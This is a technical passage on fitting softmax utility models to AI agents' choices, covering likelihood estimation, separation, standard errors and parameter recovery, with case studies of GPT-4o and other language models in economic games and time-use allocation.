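The agent in the earlier example can either keep ten dollars and leave the other player two, or split equally, with each player getting six dollars on menu 1 and four dollars on menu 2. If it keeps the ten dollars in 27 of 100 runs on menu 1 and in 50 of 100 on menu 2, the maximum-likelihood estimates are a guilt weight β of 0.75 and a noise scale λ of about two dollars. With two menus and two unknowns, a researcher can find both values by hand. With more menus, finding them takes a computer search that maximizes the same likelihood.

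### The log-likelihood

If the runs are independent, the probability of all the observed choices is the product of their separate probabilities. For these 200 runs it is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁶ even at the best parameter values. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ n(m, a) × log P(a | m)

Here n(m, a) is the number of runs on menu m in which the agent took action a, and P(a | m) is the probability that the softmax rule predicts for that action. (The formula leaves out the number of orders in which the choices could have come, which is the same for all parameter values.)

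Dividing the counts on one menu by the number of runs gives the observed frequencies f(a), and the menu's contribution per run splits into two parts:

Σ f(a) × log P(a) = Σ f(a) × log f(a) − Σ f(a) × log(f(a)/P(a))

The parameters don't appear in the sum of f(a) × log f(a), so the search can change only the last term. That term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the observed to the predicted frequencies, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Maximizing the likelihood therefore means minimizing the sum of this divergence over menus, with each menu weighted by its number of runs. If a researcher reads the probabilities from token logits, the same minimization works with those probabilities in place of f(a).

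The divergence is especially sensitive to errors where the model gives almost no probability to an action the agent sometimes takes. If an agent takes an action 27% of the time and the model predicts 40%, the divergence is 0.037 per run. If the agent takes an action 2% of the time and the model predicts 0.01%, the divergence is 0.086, although the prediction is off by only two percentage points. A few careless answers on easy menus can therefore raise the estimated λ considerably.

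### From log-odds to parameters

The observed log-odds of keeping the money are log(27/73) = −0.995 on menu 1 and log(50/50) = 0 on menu 2. Setting them equal to the utility gaps divided by λ gives

(4 − 8β)/λ = −0.995

(6 − 8β)/λ = 0

The equation for menu 2 holds only if 8β = 6, so β is 0.75 whatever λ is. With that value, the gap on menu 1 is 4 − 6 = −2 dollars, and λ = 2/0.995, or about 2.01. The log-likelihood is

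27 × log 0.27 + 73 × log 0.73 + 100 × log 0.5 = −127.64

No model could fit these counts better, because the predicted frequencies already equal the observed ones. For the same reason, the perfect fit is not evidence for the guilt model.

The estimates also predict behavior on menus that the agent hasn't seen. If the equal split gives each player eight dollars, keeping the ten is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and the gap is −4. The log-odds are −4/2.01 = −1.99, so the predicted probability of keeping the money is about 12%. Because of sampling error in the two observed frequencies, the 95% interval for this prediction runs from about 5% to 26%.

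When there are more menus than parameters, usually no single set of parameter values satisfies the equations for every menu. McFadden describes a shortcut by the statistician Joseph Berkson for experiments with many repetitions of each menu. The researcher calculates the observed log-odds for every menu and regresses them on the differences in attributes, giving more weight to menus with more runs and with frequencies nearer one half. McFadden cites simulations in which this did somewhat better than maximum likelihood in small samples. If the agent makes the same choice in every run of a menu, the log-odds are infinite and the regression can't use that menu, although maximum likelihood can.

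### How the search finds the peak

Suppose utility is linear, so that each action's utility is a sum of attributes x multiplied by weights θ. Let w = θ/λ be the scaled weights, which are what choices actually determine. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the scaled weight on attribute k is

Σ [n(m, a) − N(m) × P(a | m)] × x(a, k)

where N(m) is the number of runs on menu m and x(a, k) is the amount of attribute k in action a. This is the observed total of the attribute over all chosen actions minus the total that the model predicts. At the peak every slope is zero. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, puts the condition in terms of averages: the average of each attribute among the chosen options must be the same in the data as in the model.

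In the running example, the agent received 1,408 dollars over the 200 runs. Suppose the search starts at β = 1 and λ = 4.02, the pair that fits menu 1 but not menu 2. The model then predicts a total of 1,335 dollars, so the search should raise the weight on the agent's own payoff. The model also predicts a total lead of 519 dollars, but the actual lead was 616, which suggests a smaller penalty on the lead.

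That suggestion is wrong. The scaled penalty β/λ is 0.25 at the start and 0.37 at the peak, because a higher weight on own payoff requires a higher penalty to fit menu 1. Newton's method accounts for this interaction by using second derivatives as well as slopes. From the same start, it reaches β = 0.745 and λ = 1.97 in one step.

The log-likelihood has only one peak in the scaled weights because it is *concave*, meaning that it never curves upwards. Any point where its slopes are all zero is therefore a highest point. Each run contributes the scaled utility of the chosen action minus log Σ exp(scaled utility) over the menu. The first term is linear in the weights and the second never curves downwards, so their difference never curves upwards. The second derivatives of this difference are minus the variances and covariances of the attributes under the predicted probabilities, and a variance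 can't be negative. Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, show that if the attributes vary enough to identify the weights, standard optimization software can solve the problem and the estimates converge on the true values as data accumulate.

The log-likelihood is not concave in β and λ, because the model multiplies one by the other. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* makes this point about precision and utility parameters in general. Searching over β and λ instead of the scaled weights doesn't create additional peaks, but it can create long, nearly flat stretches where λ is large and the search makes little progress. It is therefore better to fit the scaled weights and convert them afterwards.

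### When one starting point is not enough

With nonlinear utility, the likelihood can have several peaks. For the earlier agent that took a long-shot gamble a third of the time, the likelihood with λ fixed at 1 has two equally high peaks, at a risk aversion γ of about 0.32 and at γ = 2. Searches that start from γ = 0 and γ = 5 stop at different peaks. The likelihood can also have several peaks in mixed logit and in models that divide the runs into hidden types.

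Hess, Bunch and Daly (2025), in *Get me out of this hole*, complain that most studies acknowledge the risk of stopping at a local peak but still use a single starting point. The usual precaution is to start from many random points and keep the highest peak found, but no number of starts guarantees that this is the highest peak overall. If two peaks are almost equally high, the higher one in the sample may also be the wrong one, since a little more data could reverse their order.

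Hess and colleagues propose a more systematic search based on the *profile likelihood*. The researcher fixes one parameter at a series of values around its estimate, maximizes over all the others each time, and checks whether the log-likelihood rises above the original peak. On a well-known data set of travel choices, the search found higher peaks for both kinds of model, some of which had substantially different policy implications. They also warn against relying on the software's report of convergence alone. The researcher should check that the slopes of the log-likelihood are close to zero and that its surface curves downwards in every direction.

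### A selfish model and a wrong sign

If we leave out guilt by setting β to zero, money is the only attribute and the precision 1/λ is the only unknown. An agent that chose by coin toss would receive 1,500 dollars on average over these 200 runs, but the actual agent received 1,408. The estimated precision is therefore negative, about −0.07, which in this model means that the agent slightly avoids money.

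| Model | Precision 1/λ | Keeps, menu 1 | Keeps, menu 2 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt (β = 0.75) | 0.50 | 27% | 50% | −127.64 |
| Selfish, any precision | −0.07 | 43% | 39% | −135.35 |
| Selfish, precision at least zero | 0 | 50% | 50% | −138.63 |

A negative precision λ means that the agent takes actions more often the lower their utility, which contradicts the choice rule. Many programs therefore require λ to be positive. When the best-fitting λ is negative, the search then stops at zero, and the researcher concludes that the agent chooses at random. The unrestricted estimate is more useful because it shows that the agent responds to something the utility function leaves out.

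The selfish model with negative precision predicts that the agent keeps the money less often on menu 2, where keeping brings a larger gain, but the agent keeps it more often there. This suggests that the agent prefers more money to less, and that something else lowers the utility of keeping it on both menus. Adding a guilt term to represent this raises the log-likelihood by 7.7 units over the best selfish model, well above the one-unit penalty that Akaike's criterion applies for the extra parameter.

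The missing cost need not be guilt, however. The lead is eight dollars on both menus, so a fixed reluctance to choose an option labelled "keep" would fit exactly as well. A researcher would need menus with different leads to tell the two apart. (The prediction for the 8–8 split is the same either way, since the lead is again eight dollars.)

### Standard errors

The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, the more precisely the data determine the parameters. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Inverting its negative gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimates. On a menu of two actions, each entry of the negative Hessian is N × p(1−p) times the product of two attribute differences. McFadden notes that the observed choices don't appear in this matrix, so a researcher with a rough guess of the parameters can calculate the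 standard errors before running the agent.

For the running example, the scaled weight on own payoff is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.15, and the scaled penalty on the lead is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.10. Their errors have a correlation of 0.98. Since β is the penalty divided by the weight on own payoff, its standard error has to take this correlation into account. The *delta method* does so by treating the ratio as a straight line near the estimate. With a for the weight on own payoff and b for the penalty,

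Var(β) ≈ [Var(b) − 2β × Cov(a, b) + β² × Var(a)] / a²

This gives a standard error of about 0.05. Leaving out the covariance would give 0.30. Software usually lists only the separate standard errors, so the researcher has to request the full covariance matrix.

A standard error of 0.05 implies a 95% interval for β from 0.65 to 0.85. The 95% profile likelihood interval runs from 0.67 to 0.95. By the usual rule, it contains every value of β for which the log-likelihood, after maximizing over λ, is within 1.92 of the peak. It extends further upwards because an agent with stronger guilt and noisier choices (β = 0.95, λ = 4.4) still fits the counts fairly well. The ratio is far from linear here, and I would trust the profile interval over the delta method whenever the weight in the denominator is only a few standard errors from zero.

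These calculations leave out the quirks of individual menus. If such quirks shift the log-odds on each menu up or down by about 0.5, the standard error of β is about 0.14 instead of 0.05, and more runs on these two menus would not bring it below 0.13.

Resampling whole menus accounts for such quirks. The researcher draws menus at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original experiment, keeps all the runs on each menu drawn, and fits the model again. After several hundred repetitions, the spread of the estimates is the standard error. If the agent made several decisions within one conversation, the researcher should draw whole conversations instead. The method needs at least a few dozen menus. With only two, half of the resamples would contain the same menu twice, and the researcher couldn't estimate β from them.

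### What the estimate means when the model is wrong

If no parameter values reproduce the agent's true action probabilities, more runs still bring the estimate closer to the *pseudo-true value*, which minimizes the divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones.

Suppose the agent keeps the money 30% of the time on the menu with the 8–8 split, rather than the 12% the model predicted. Fitting all three menus with equal numbers of runs gives β = 0.84 and λ = 4.5. With four times as many runs on the new menu as on each of the others, β is 0.89 and λ is 5.6. This difference would persist even with a million runs. When the model is wrong, the values that the estimates approach depend partly on which menus the researcher chose and how often they ran each one. Two studies of the same agent can therefore report different guilt weights even if both calculate correctly.

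The Hessian alone no longer gives the right standard errors in this case. Hess and colleagues give the general formula, known as the *sandwich*:

A⁻¹ × B × A⁻¹ / N

A is the average Hessian per observation, B is the variance of the slope that each observation contributes, and N is the number of observations. If the model is right, B equals −A, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. To allow for menu quirks, the researcher adds up the slopes within each menu and treats each menu as one observation. These robust standard errors measure how far the estimate may be from the pseudo-true value, but the pseudo-true value may itself misdescribe the agent.

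### Agents that never deviate

Suppose a different agent faces the same two menus, never keeps the money on menu 1, and always keeps it on menu 2. Any β between 0.5 and 0.75 makes the observed action the better one on both menus. At β = 0.625, the observed action is better by one dollar on each menu, and the log-likelihood is −62.7 for λ = 1, −25.4 for λ = 0.5 and −0.009 for λ = 0.1. For every β in this range, the log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero, a perfect fit, as λ shrinks, so it has no maximum.

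Statisticians call this *separation*. In logistic regression, it is *complete* if some set of weights puts every chosen option strictly ahead, and *quasi-complete* if some of the options tie. Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that at least one estimate is infinite exactly when the data show either kind of separation (cited in Kosmidis and Firth, 2018, *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*).

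Software often fails to report the problem. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of American basketball teams from 262 games, using a model in which the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two teams' strengths. The Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games, so their estimated strength should have been minus infinity. A standard program reported −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and gave no warning. Taken at face value, those numbers provide no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who won 13 of 17.

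In the two-menu example, a program might stop at λ = 0.05 and report β = 0.625 with a standard error of about 10. The estimate is the midpoint between the two bounds. It depends on the menus and would be the same for any agent that made these choices. The standard error is also meaningless, since the choices restrict β to between 0.5 and 0.75.

Separation can occur even in large samples. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a regression with about 5.5 million observations and 37 explanatory variables. Separation is probably more common with capable AI agents because they make few random errors. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) had versions of ChatGPT judge which of two bingo cages a sample of balls came from. GPT-3.5 did worse than people, but in a limited test o1 chose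 the more probable cage almost every time. A researcher can check for separation before fitting with linear programming, a standard method for finding weights that satisfy a list of inequalities.

Quasi-complete separation can be less harmful than complete separation. Suppose the agent never keeps the money on menu 1 but keeps it in 50 of 100 runs on menu 2. Both scaled weights are still infinite and λ still goes to zero, but only β = 0.75 makes the agent indifferent on menu 2. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that combinations of infinite parameters can often have finite estimates with ordinary standard errors, as the log-odds on menu 2 do here. According to the paper, meaningful estimation is impossible under complete separation.

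### Remedies for separation

The best remedy is to collect choices on harder menus. An agent with β = 0.625 would be indifferent on a menu that offers an equal split of five dollars each, so the agent's choice on that menu cuts the range for β in half. The researcher can keep halving the range until the agent chooses differently from run to run, when the data also determine λ. For a very consistent agent, this may require differences of a few cents, where position bias could decide the choice.

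If new data are unavailable, a prior distribution can keep the estimates finite by making extreme values less plausible. The estimate of λ then depends heavily on the prior, because the data show only that λ is small. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) calls separation "surprisingly common" and proposes a default prior whose scale can be interpreted directly in terms of the regression coefficients. Helzner also puts a prior on the precision, and samples from the whole range of plausible parameter values instead of looking for a peak. For the agent in the example, the sampled values of β would be spread across the permitted range if the prior allowed small values of λ.

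Kosmidis and Firth recommend a penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. They prove that it always gives finite estimates in logistic regression when no attribute is redundant. With two menus and two weights, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a run to each count, as if the agent had kept the money in 0.5 of 101 runs on menu 1 and 100.5 of 101 on menu 2. This gives β = 0.625 and λ = 0.19. With 1,000 runs per menu and equally consistent choices, λ would be 0.13, so its value depends on the number of runs as much as on the agent.

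The penalized standard error of β is 0.024, which implies a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.67. This interval is too narrow, because the data are just as compatible with 0.55 or 0.70. Kosmidis and Firth warn that such intervals can fail to contain the true value when the true weights are large.

A researcher can also report only the bounds. Krishnamurthy argues that if an agent simply maximizes its utility, its choices give only inequalities, and the proper result is the set of utility functions that satisfy them. For this agent, the researcher would report that β lies between 0.5 and 0.75 and that λ is probably below about 0.2. The bounds are often enough to predict choices on new menus. For example, if an equal split gives seven dollars each, every β in the range implies that the agent will split. Penalties are convenient for fitting hundreds of agents automatically, but for a single agent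 the bounds describe the evidence more accurately.

### Recovering known parameters

Before applying the method to a real agent, the researcher should test it on simulated agents whose parameters are known. The researcher chooses values of β and λ, uses the softmax rule to draw choices for the planned menus and number of runs, and fits the model to those choices. Repeating this a few hundred times shows whether the estimates center on the chosen values and whether the 95% intervals contain them about 95% of the time.

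Reverdy and Leonard simulated a decision-maker with ten options and a true precision of 4, and fitted the model 100 times at each sample size. With fewer than about 50 choices, the average estimate of the precision was too high. In a small sample, the agent often chooses the best option nearly every time by chance, which makes it look more consistent than it is. Beyond about 100 choices, the spread of the estimates closely matched the standard errors from the Hessian.

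Simulation can also show that an experiment is too small. With 25 runs per menu instead of 100, the estimated precision for an agent with β = 0.75 and λ = 2.01 would be zero or negative by chance in about 6% of experiments. A negative estimate from so few runs would therefore be only weak evidence that the utility function is wrong.

Checking the parameters one at a time can miss a problem. Helzner's simulations passed a standard calibration test for each parameter separately, even though the choices hardly distinguished beliefs from utilities. Plotting the estimates of each pair of parameters against each other shows whether a change in one can offset a change in the other. Recovery tests also assume that the simulated agent follows the fitted model, so the researcher should also simulate agents that follow a rival model, such as an altruist or an agent that dislikes the word "keep", and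 see what guilt weight the method assigns to them.

The whole procedure, for a utility function in which the weight on own payoff is 1, is as follows:

```
BEFORE COLLECTING DATA
  choose the utility function, the menus and the runs per menu
  for several plausible values of θ and λ:
      repeat 500 times:
          simulate choices on the planned menus
          fit the model and store the estimates and intervals
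      compare the estimates with the true values
      compare the coverage of the intervals with 95%
  if recovery is poor: change the menus or add runs, and start again

AFTER COLLECTING DATA
  count n(m, a) for every menu m and action a
  use a linear program to check for separation
  if separation is complete:
      add harder menus, or report bounds and stop
  for each starting point (one is enough if utility is linear in θ):
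      maximize Σ n(m, a) × log P(a | m) over 1/λ and θ/λ
  keep the highest peak
  check that the slopes are near zero and the Hessian curves downwards
  if 1/λ is negative: look for a missing term in the utility function
  otherwise: divide the scaled weights by 1/λ to get θ
  resample whole menus and refit to get standard errors
  simulate from the fitted values and check recovery once more
```

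## Comparing an agent with people: GPT-4o in three economic games

A researcher can compare an AI agent with people by fitting the same utility function to the choices each makes from the same menus. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-4o. It took the games, payoffs and utility function from *Estimating social preferences and Kantian morality in strategic interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) and fitted that function to GPT-4o's answers. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and is a poor guide to current models, so the case is mainly useful for its method.

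### The games and the answers

Each game has two players and four payoffs in points, with T > R > P > S. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second sees this before choosing. Both receive R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S and the defector T.

In the trust game, the first player can decline to invest, in which case both players receive P. If the first player invests, the second can return part of the gain, so that both receive R, or keep it all, which leaves T for the second player and S for the investor. In the ultimatum game, the first player can split 100 points equally or propose to keep T and give P to the other player. The second player can accept or reject an unequal proposal, and if they reject it, both receive S.

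Each game has six payoff variants, making 18 in all. Lu and colleagues ran all 18 in each of 50 sessions, with a fresh conversation for each variant and a temperature of 1. GPT-4o stated what it would do at every decision point in both roles, and then guessed what percentage of other participants would do the same. It had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning. Lu and colleagues excluded the 3.2% of answers that broke the format.

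| Decision | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's guess about others | People | People's guess about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 97% | 53% | 30% | 33% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 98% | 67% | 31% | 28% |
| Cooperate after defection | 2% | 33% | 6% | 11% |
| Invest | 97% | 59% | 44% | 42% |
| Give back | 95% | 64% | 33% | 28% |
| Propose an equal split | 96% | 61% | 51% | 50% |
| Accept an unequal split | 92% | 63% | 91% | 83% |

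The 112 people in the original experiment guessed fairly well how the others would play. GPT-4o cooperated nearly every time but predicted much less cooperation from others.

### Envy, guilt and the Kantian term

The utility of a strategy x, given beliefs ŷ about the other player, is

u(x) = (1 − κ) × own(x, ŷ) + κ × own(x, x) − α × behind(x, ŷ) − β × ahead(x, ŷ)

A strategy is a plan for every decision point in both roles. The term own(x, ŷ) is the agent's expected payoff, averaged over the two roles because each is equally likely. The terms behind(x, ŷ) and ahead(x, ŷ) are its expected shortfall and expected lead. As in Fehr and Schmidt's function, the envy weight α multiplies the shortfall and the guilt weight β multiplies the lead.

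The new term, own(x, x), is the payoff the agent would expect if the other player followed the same strategy. Its weight, κ, is called the Kantian weight, after Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everybody to follow. Unlike altruism, valuing this term doesn't require the agent to care what the other player receives.

In the dilemma with T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, GPT-4o guessed on average that 50% of others would cooperate when moving first, 63% would cooperate after cooperation and 32% would cooperate after defection. The table compares two strategies that cooperate when moving first and defect if the other player has defected. If the other player has cooperated, the reciprocal strategy cooperates too, while the opportunistic strategy defects.

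| | Reciprocal | Opportunistic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected own payoff | 31.0 | 42.3 |
| Own payoff if both players use the strategy | 45 | 50 |
| Expected shortfall | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected lead | 0 | 20 |

Two opportunists would each receive 10 when moving first and 90 when moving second, an average of 50. Two reciprocators would always receive 45 each. A Kantian agent therefore favors exploitation in this dilemma, while a guilty agent opposes it, which helps separate κ from β. In the other five dilemmas R is above 50, so a Kantian agent favors reciprocity.

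The softmax rule applies to whole strategies, eight in the dilemma and four in each of the other games. A decision therefore affects a strategy's utility only in proportion to the probability the agent assigns to facing that decision. If the agent is almost sure that nobody will make it an unequal offer, the model predicts that the agent will accept or reject such an offer nearly at random.

### The estimates for GPT-4o and people

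Lu and colleagues estimated all four parameters by maximum likelihood. The table gives the results with standard errors in brackets.

| Parameter | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Envy weight α | 0.035 (0.005) | 0.16 (0.01) |
| Guilt weight β | 0.61 (0.014) | 0.24 (0.02) |
| Kantian weight κ | 0.05 (0.014) | 0.10 (0.01) |
| Noise scale λ | 1.77 (0.08) | 7.19 (0.45) |

The weights on the two own-payoff terms add up to one, so in both columns λ is in points and the other weights are on the same scale. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that GPT-4o has a much stronger aversion to being ahead than people do, and almost no aversion to being behind. *LLM economicus?* found the same pattern in other models.

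Applying both sets of weights to the dilemma above, with GPT-4o's beliefs held fixed, shows how large these differences are. With GPT-4o's weights, the reciprocal strategy is worth 31.3 points and the opportunistic one 30.0. With the human weights, they are worth 30.1 and 35.9, so the difference in weights alone reverses the preferred strategy.

The human column averages over people who differ from one another. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that two or three types describe their participants well. All the types had a Kantian concern, combined with a dislike of being ahead, being behind, or both. The types found depend on the analysis, since an earlier draft (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021) reported two types, one of them spiteful. GPT-4o could therefore differ from the average person and still resemble some people.

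Pooling also affects λ because fitting one set of weights to a mixed group makes differences between its members look like noise. GPT-4o's answers all come from a single model, so the fourfold gap in λ probably overstates how much more consistently it chooses than an individual person does.

### What the choices can determine

Lu and colleagues don't report the following calculations, but they need only the published payoffs and choice rates. Leave κ aside and consider a second player who has seen the first cooperate. Cooperating gives R with no inequality, and defecting gives T with a lead of T − S. The second player should therefore cooperate when

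β > (T − R)/(T − S)

| T, R, P, S | Lowest β that favors cooperation | GPT-4o cooperates | People cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 0.5625 | 90% | 15% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.4375 | 100% | 20% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.3125 | 98% | 31% |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.25 | 100% | 29% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.1875 | 100% | 40% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.083 | 98% | 50% |

People cooperate more as the threshold falls, as the model predicts. GPT-4o cooperates almost everywhere, so the dilemmas mainly show that its guilt weight, β, is at least about 0.56. An agent with a β of 2 would make nearly the same choices.

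A small number of defections keeps the estimate down at 0.61. The same threshold applies to giving back in the trust game, where it is 0.5 in two variants. GPT-4o gave back in 86% and 88% of runs on those two, and in 98% to 100% on the other four. Across the 12 variants of both games, it failed to reciprocate about 22 times, and about 18 of these failures were in the three variants with the highest thresholds. GPT-4o therefore did respond slightly to payoffs, which Lu and colleagues' description of it as largely insensitive to them leaves out. How far the estimate is from the floor depends on those 18 or so answers and on the softmax rule's assumption about how quickly errors disappear away from the threshold.

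Those answers also change with the prompt. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with each point worth $50 or $5,000 instead of $0.50. The averages stayed roughly the same, and they report that the stakes made no difference. But in one of the two trust variants with a threshold of 0.5, GPT-4o gave back in 66% of runs at $50 and 92% at $5,000.

The estimate of the envy weight, α, depends largely on one variant of the ultimatum game. A player who accepts an 85–15 split gets 15 points and ends up 70 behind the other player, while rejecting it leaves both with 10. Accepting is better if α is below 5/70, or about 0.07. GPT-4o accepted this split in 54% of runs and every other split in at least 96%, so this is the only ultimatum variant where it was close to indifferent.

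GPT-4o's stated beliefs explain most of its equal proposals in the ultimatum game, which might otherwise seem to be evidence of guilt. It guessed that 72% of others would accept a 60–40 split. Proposing that split would then earn it 0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 10 = 46 points on average, less than the certain 50 from an equal split. On the other five variants, an unequal proposal would earn it at most three points more than an equal one. A selfish agent with these beliefs would therefore propose equal splits about as often as unequal ones, or more often, depending on the variant and λ. In fact, 96% of people accepted the 60–40 split, and a selfish agent who knew this would have proposed it.

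This reading assumes that GPT-4o acted on its stated guesses. It wrote them after choosing, so they may not have influenced its choices. If they didn't, the fitted weights also reflect the difference between those guesses and whatever did drive the choices.

### A low noise scale with little response to payoffs

GPT-4o's choices hardly change with the payoffs, even though its λ is much lower than people's. This is because λ matters only relative to the utility gaps between strategies. At the fitted weights, the reciprocal strategy's utility is 4 to 11 points higher than the opportunistic one's in five of the six dilemmas. These gaps are all more than twice λ, so the fitted model predicts the reciprocal strategy at least 92% of the time in a choice between the two. Changing the payoffs changes the gap a lot but can hardly raise a probability that is already close to one.

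A low λ therefore means that GPT-4o's answers are uniform and that the utility function can account for most of them. It doesn't show that GPT-4o weighs the payoffs. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may simply follow a rule such as "cooperate when possible", which would also produce a high β and a low λ.

Lu and colleagues call their estimates pseudo-true values, meaning the best fit within a model that may be wrong, because the strategies varied little and the answers were uniform. They don't claim to have identified GPT-4o's preferences. The standard errors are small, but Lu and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual answers, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of menus, the wording or the utility function.

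The wording of the instructions strongly affects one of the choices. For the main experiment, Lu and colleagues rewrote the human instructions to suit a language model better. With the original instructions, GPT-4o cooperated after a defection in 95% of runs instead of 2%. They call their results robust to this change, and the other choice rates did stay similar. However, a player who cooperates after a defection gives up P − S points and ends up T − S behind. To favor this in all six dilemmas, an agent would need an α below −0.25, which means it gains utility from being behind. A fit to the original wording would therefore probably have given an envy weight of the opposite sign. That fit would also have allowed a closer comparison with people, because they read the original wording.

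There is also reason to doubt that the cooperation comes from guilt. The instructions told GPT-4o to make the decisions it thought would maximize its points. In a further test, Lu and colleagues told it to be purely self-interested. It still cooperated in nearly every run after the other player had cooperated, although defecting would have earned it 5 to 45 more points. GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning, so it may not have worked out how many points each choice would earn.

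Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved almost as a selfish player would. On average they cooperated in at most 2% of runs in the dilemmas, almost never invested or gave anything back, and proposed equal splits 1% to 2% of the time. They accepted every unequal split and correctly predicted that most others would too. This is consistent with GPT-4o cooperating partly because it answers without reasoning, but differences in the models' training could also explain the results.

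Lu and colleagues fitted no parameters for these two models. The same thresholds suggest that their guilt weights are below about 0.08 and their envy weights below about 0.07. The games that give a lower bound on GPT-4o's guilt weight give only an upper bound for these models. Their choices are so uniform that the data come close to separation, so bounds would describe the weights better than point estimates.

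### Agents trained to have known weights

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents whose intended weights they knew. Each agent learned from 400 worked solutions to sequential prisoner's dilemmas. The solutions for the "rational" agent maximized its own expected payoff, and those for the "moral" agent gave equal weight to that payoff and the Kantian term. Both sets assumed the other player behaves like the average person in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. The researchers then ran the 18 variants again and refitted the model.

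| Parameter | Rational, target | Rational, estimate | Moral, target | Moral, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy weight α | 0 | −0.03 (0.01) | 0 | −0.01 (0.02) |
| Guilt weight β | 0 | 0.22 (0.01) | 0 | 0.44 (0.02) |
| Kantian weight κ | 0 | 0.17 (0.01) | 0.5 | 0.41 (0.04) |
| Noise scale λ | | 4.53 (0.09) | | 2.41 (0.11) |

The moral agent's Kantian weight came close to its target, but both guilt weights are far from zero, and the rational agent's Kantian weight moved away from its target. Lu and colleagues suggest that this last result may have occurred because the training set was too small or because the data didn't separate κ well from ordinary self-interest. If an agent expects others to act as it does, own(x, ŷ) and own(x, x) are nearly equal, so shifting weight between them changes little.

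The rational agent's estimated guilt weight of 0.22 is a compromise that doesn't describe its behavior in either game, because no single weight fits both. In the dilemmas, the agent never cooperated after the other player cooperated, which implies a β below about 0.08. In the trust game, it gave back in 55% of runs, although the trade-off between R and T is the same and the thresholds for β run from 0.17 to 0.5. The training on dilemmas apparently did not carry over to the same trade-off in a different form, and no estimator could have fixed that.

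The moral agent shows the side effect of applying softmax to whole strategies. Its estimated α is about zero, even though it rejected the 85–15 split in 98% of runs, as a strongly envious agent would. The agent guessed that 97% of others would propose an equal split, so in the fitted model its response to an unequal split hardly affects its expected utility. Its rejections therefore provide almost no evidence about α. A researcher could use them as evidence by fitting the softmax rule to each decision separately.

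### XChoice: comparing weights in daily time use

In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five language models from 2024 and early 2025 with people on a problem that involves no other player. The human data came from 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey. Each model received the respondents' characteristics, such as age, sex, race, education and income, and had to divide the 1,440 minutes of a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities.

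The utility of spending h(j) minutes on each activity j is

U = Σ w(j) × log h(j)

where each weight w(j) is a sum of the person's characteristics multiplied by coefficients θ. At the best division, one more minute must be worth the same in every activity, so w(j)/h(j) is the same for all of them. Each activity's share of the day therefore equals its share of the total weight. Qi and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately to the people and to each model, and compared the results.

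They used nonlinear least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between observed and predicted shares. This gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood only if the differences are independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance. The model has no choice probabilities and no λ. It also doesn't suit the data very well, because at least a quarter of the respondents did no work on the day they recorded, and logarithmic utility is minus infinity when someone spends zero minutes on any activity with a positive weight.

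One of Qi and colleagues' measures is the average absolute difference between a model's coefficients and the human ones. The last column shows this average recalculated from the published coefficients without those for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, which Qi and colleagues do not report themselves.

| Language model | Average difference, all characteristics | Without the two smallest groups |
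|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.189 | 0.095 |

These two groups have fewer than 50 members among the 4,307 respondents, and the human coefficients for them are too imprecise to be useful. Qi and colleagues therefore leave both groups out of their main chart but keep them in the scores, where they account for over 40% of the total difference. Without them, Qwen moves from last place to third.

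The other main measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of coefficients are proportional and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Qi and colleagues report negative values for Qwen in all three activities they compare with "other". For leisure, dropping the two groups raises the similarity from just below zero to 0.69. A comparison of weights should therefore account for how precisely each one is estimated, for instance by counting differences with large standard errors less.

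Among the larger groups, GPT-4o differs most from people for Black respondents and those living with a spouse. Living with a spouse lowers the human coefficient for work by 0.24 relative to other activities, but raises GPT-4o's by 0.05. Qi and colleagues tried to reduce such differences by giving GPT-4o and DeepSeek research articles on time use. For the spouse coefficients, GPT-4o's similarity to people rose from 0.28 to 0.74, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.70 to about zero.

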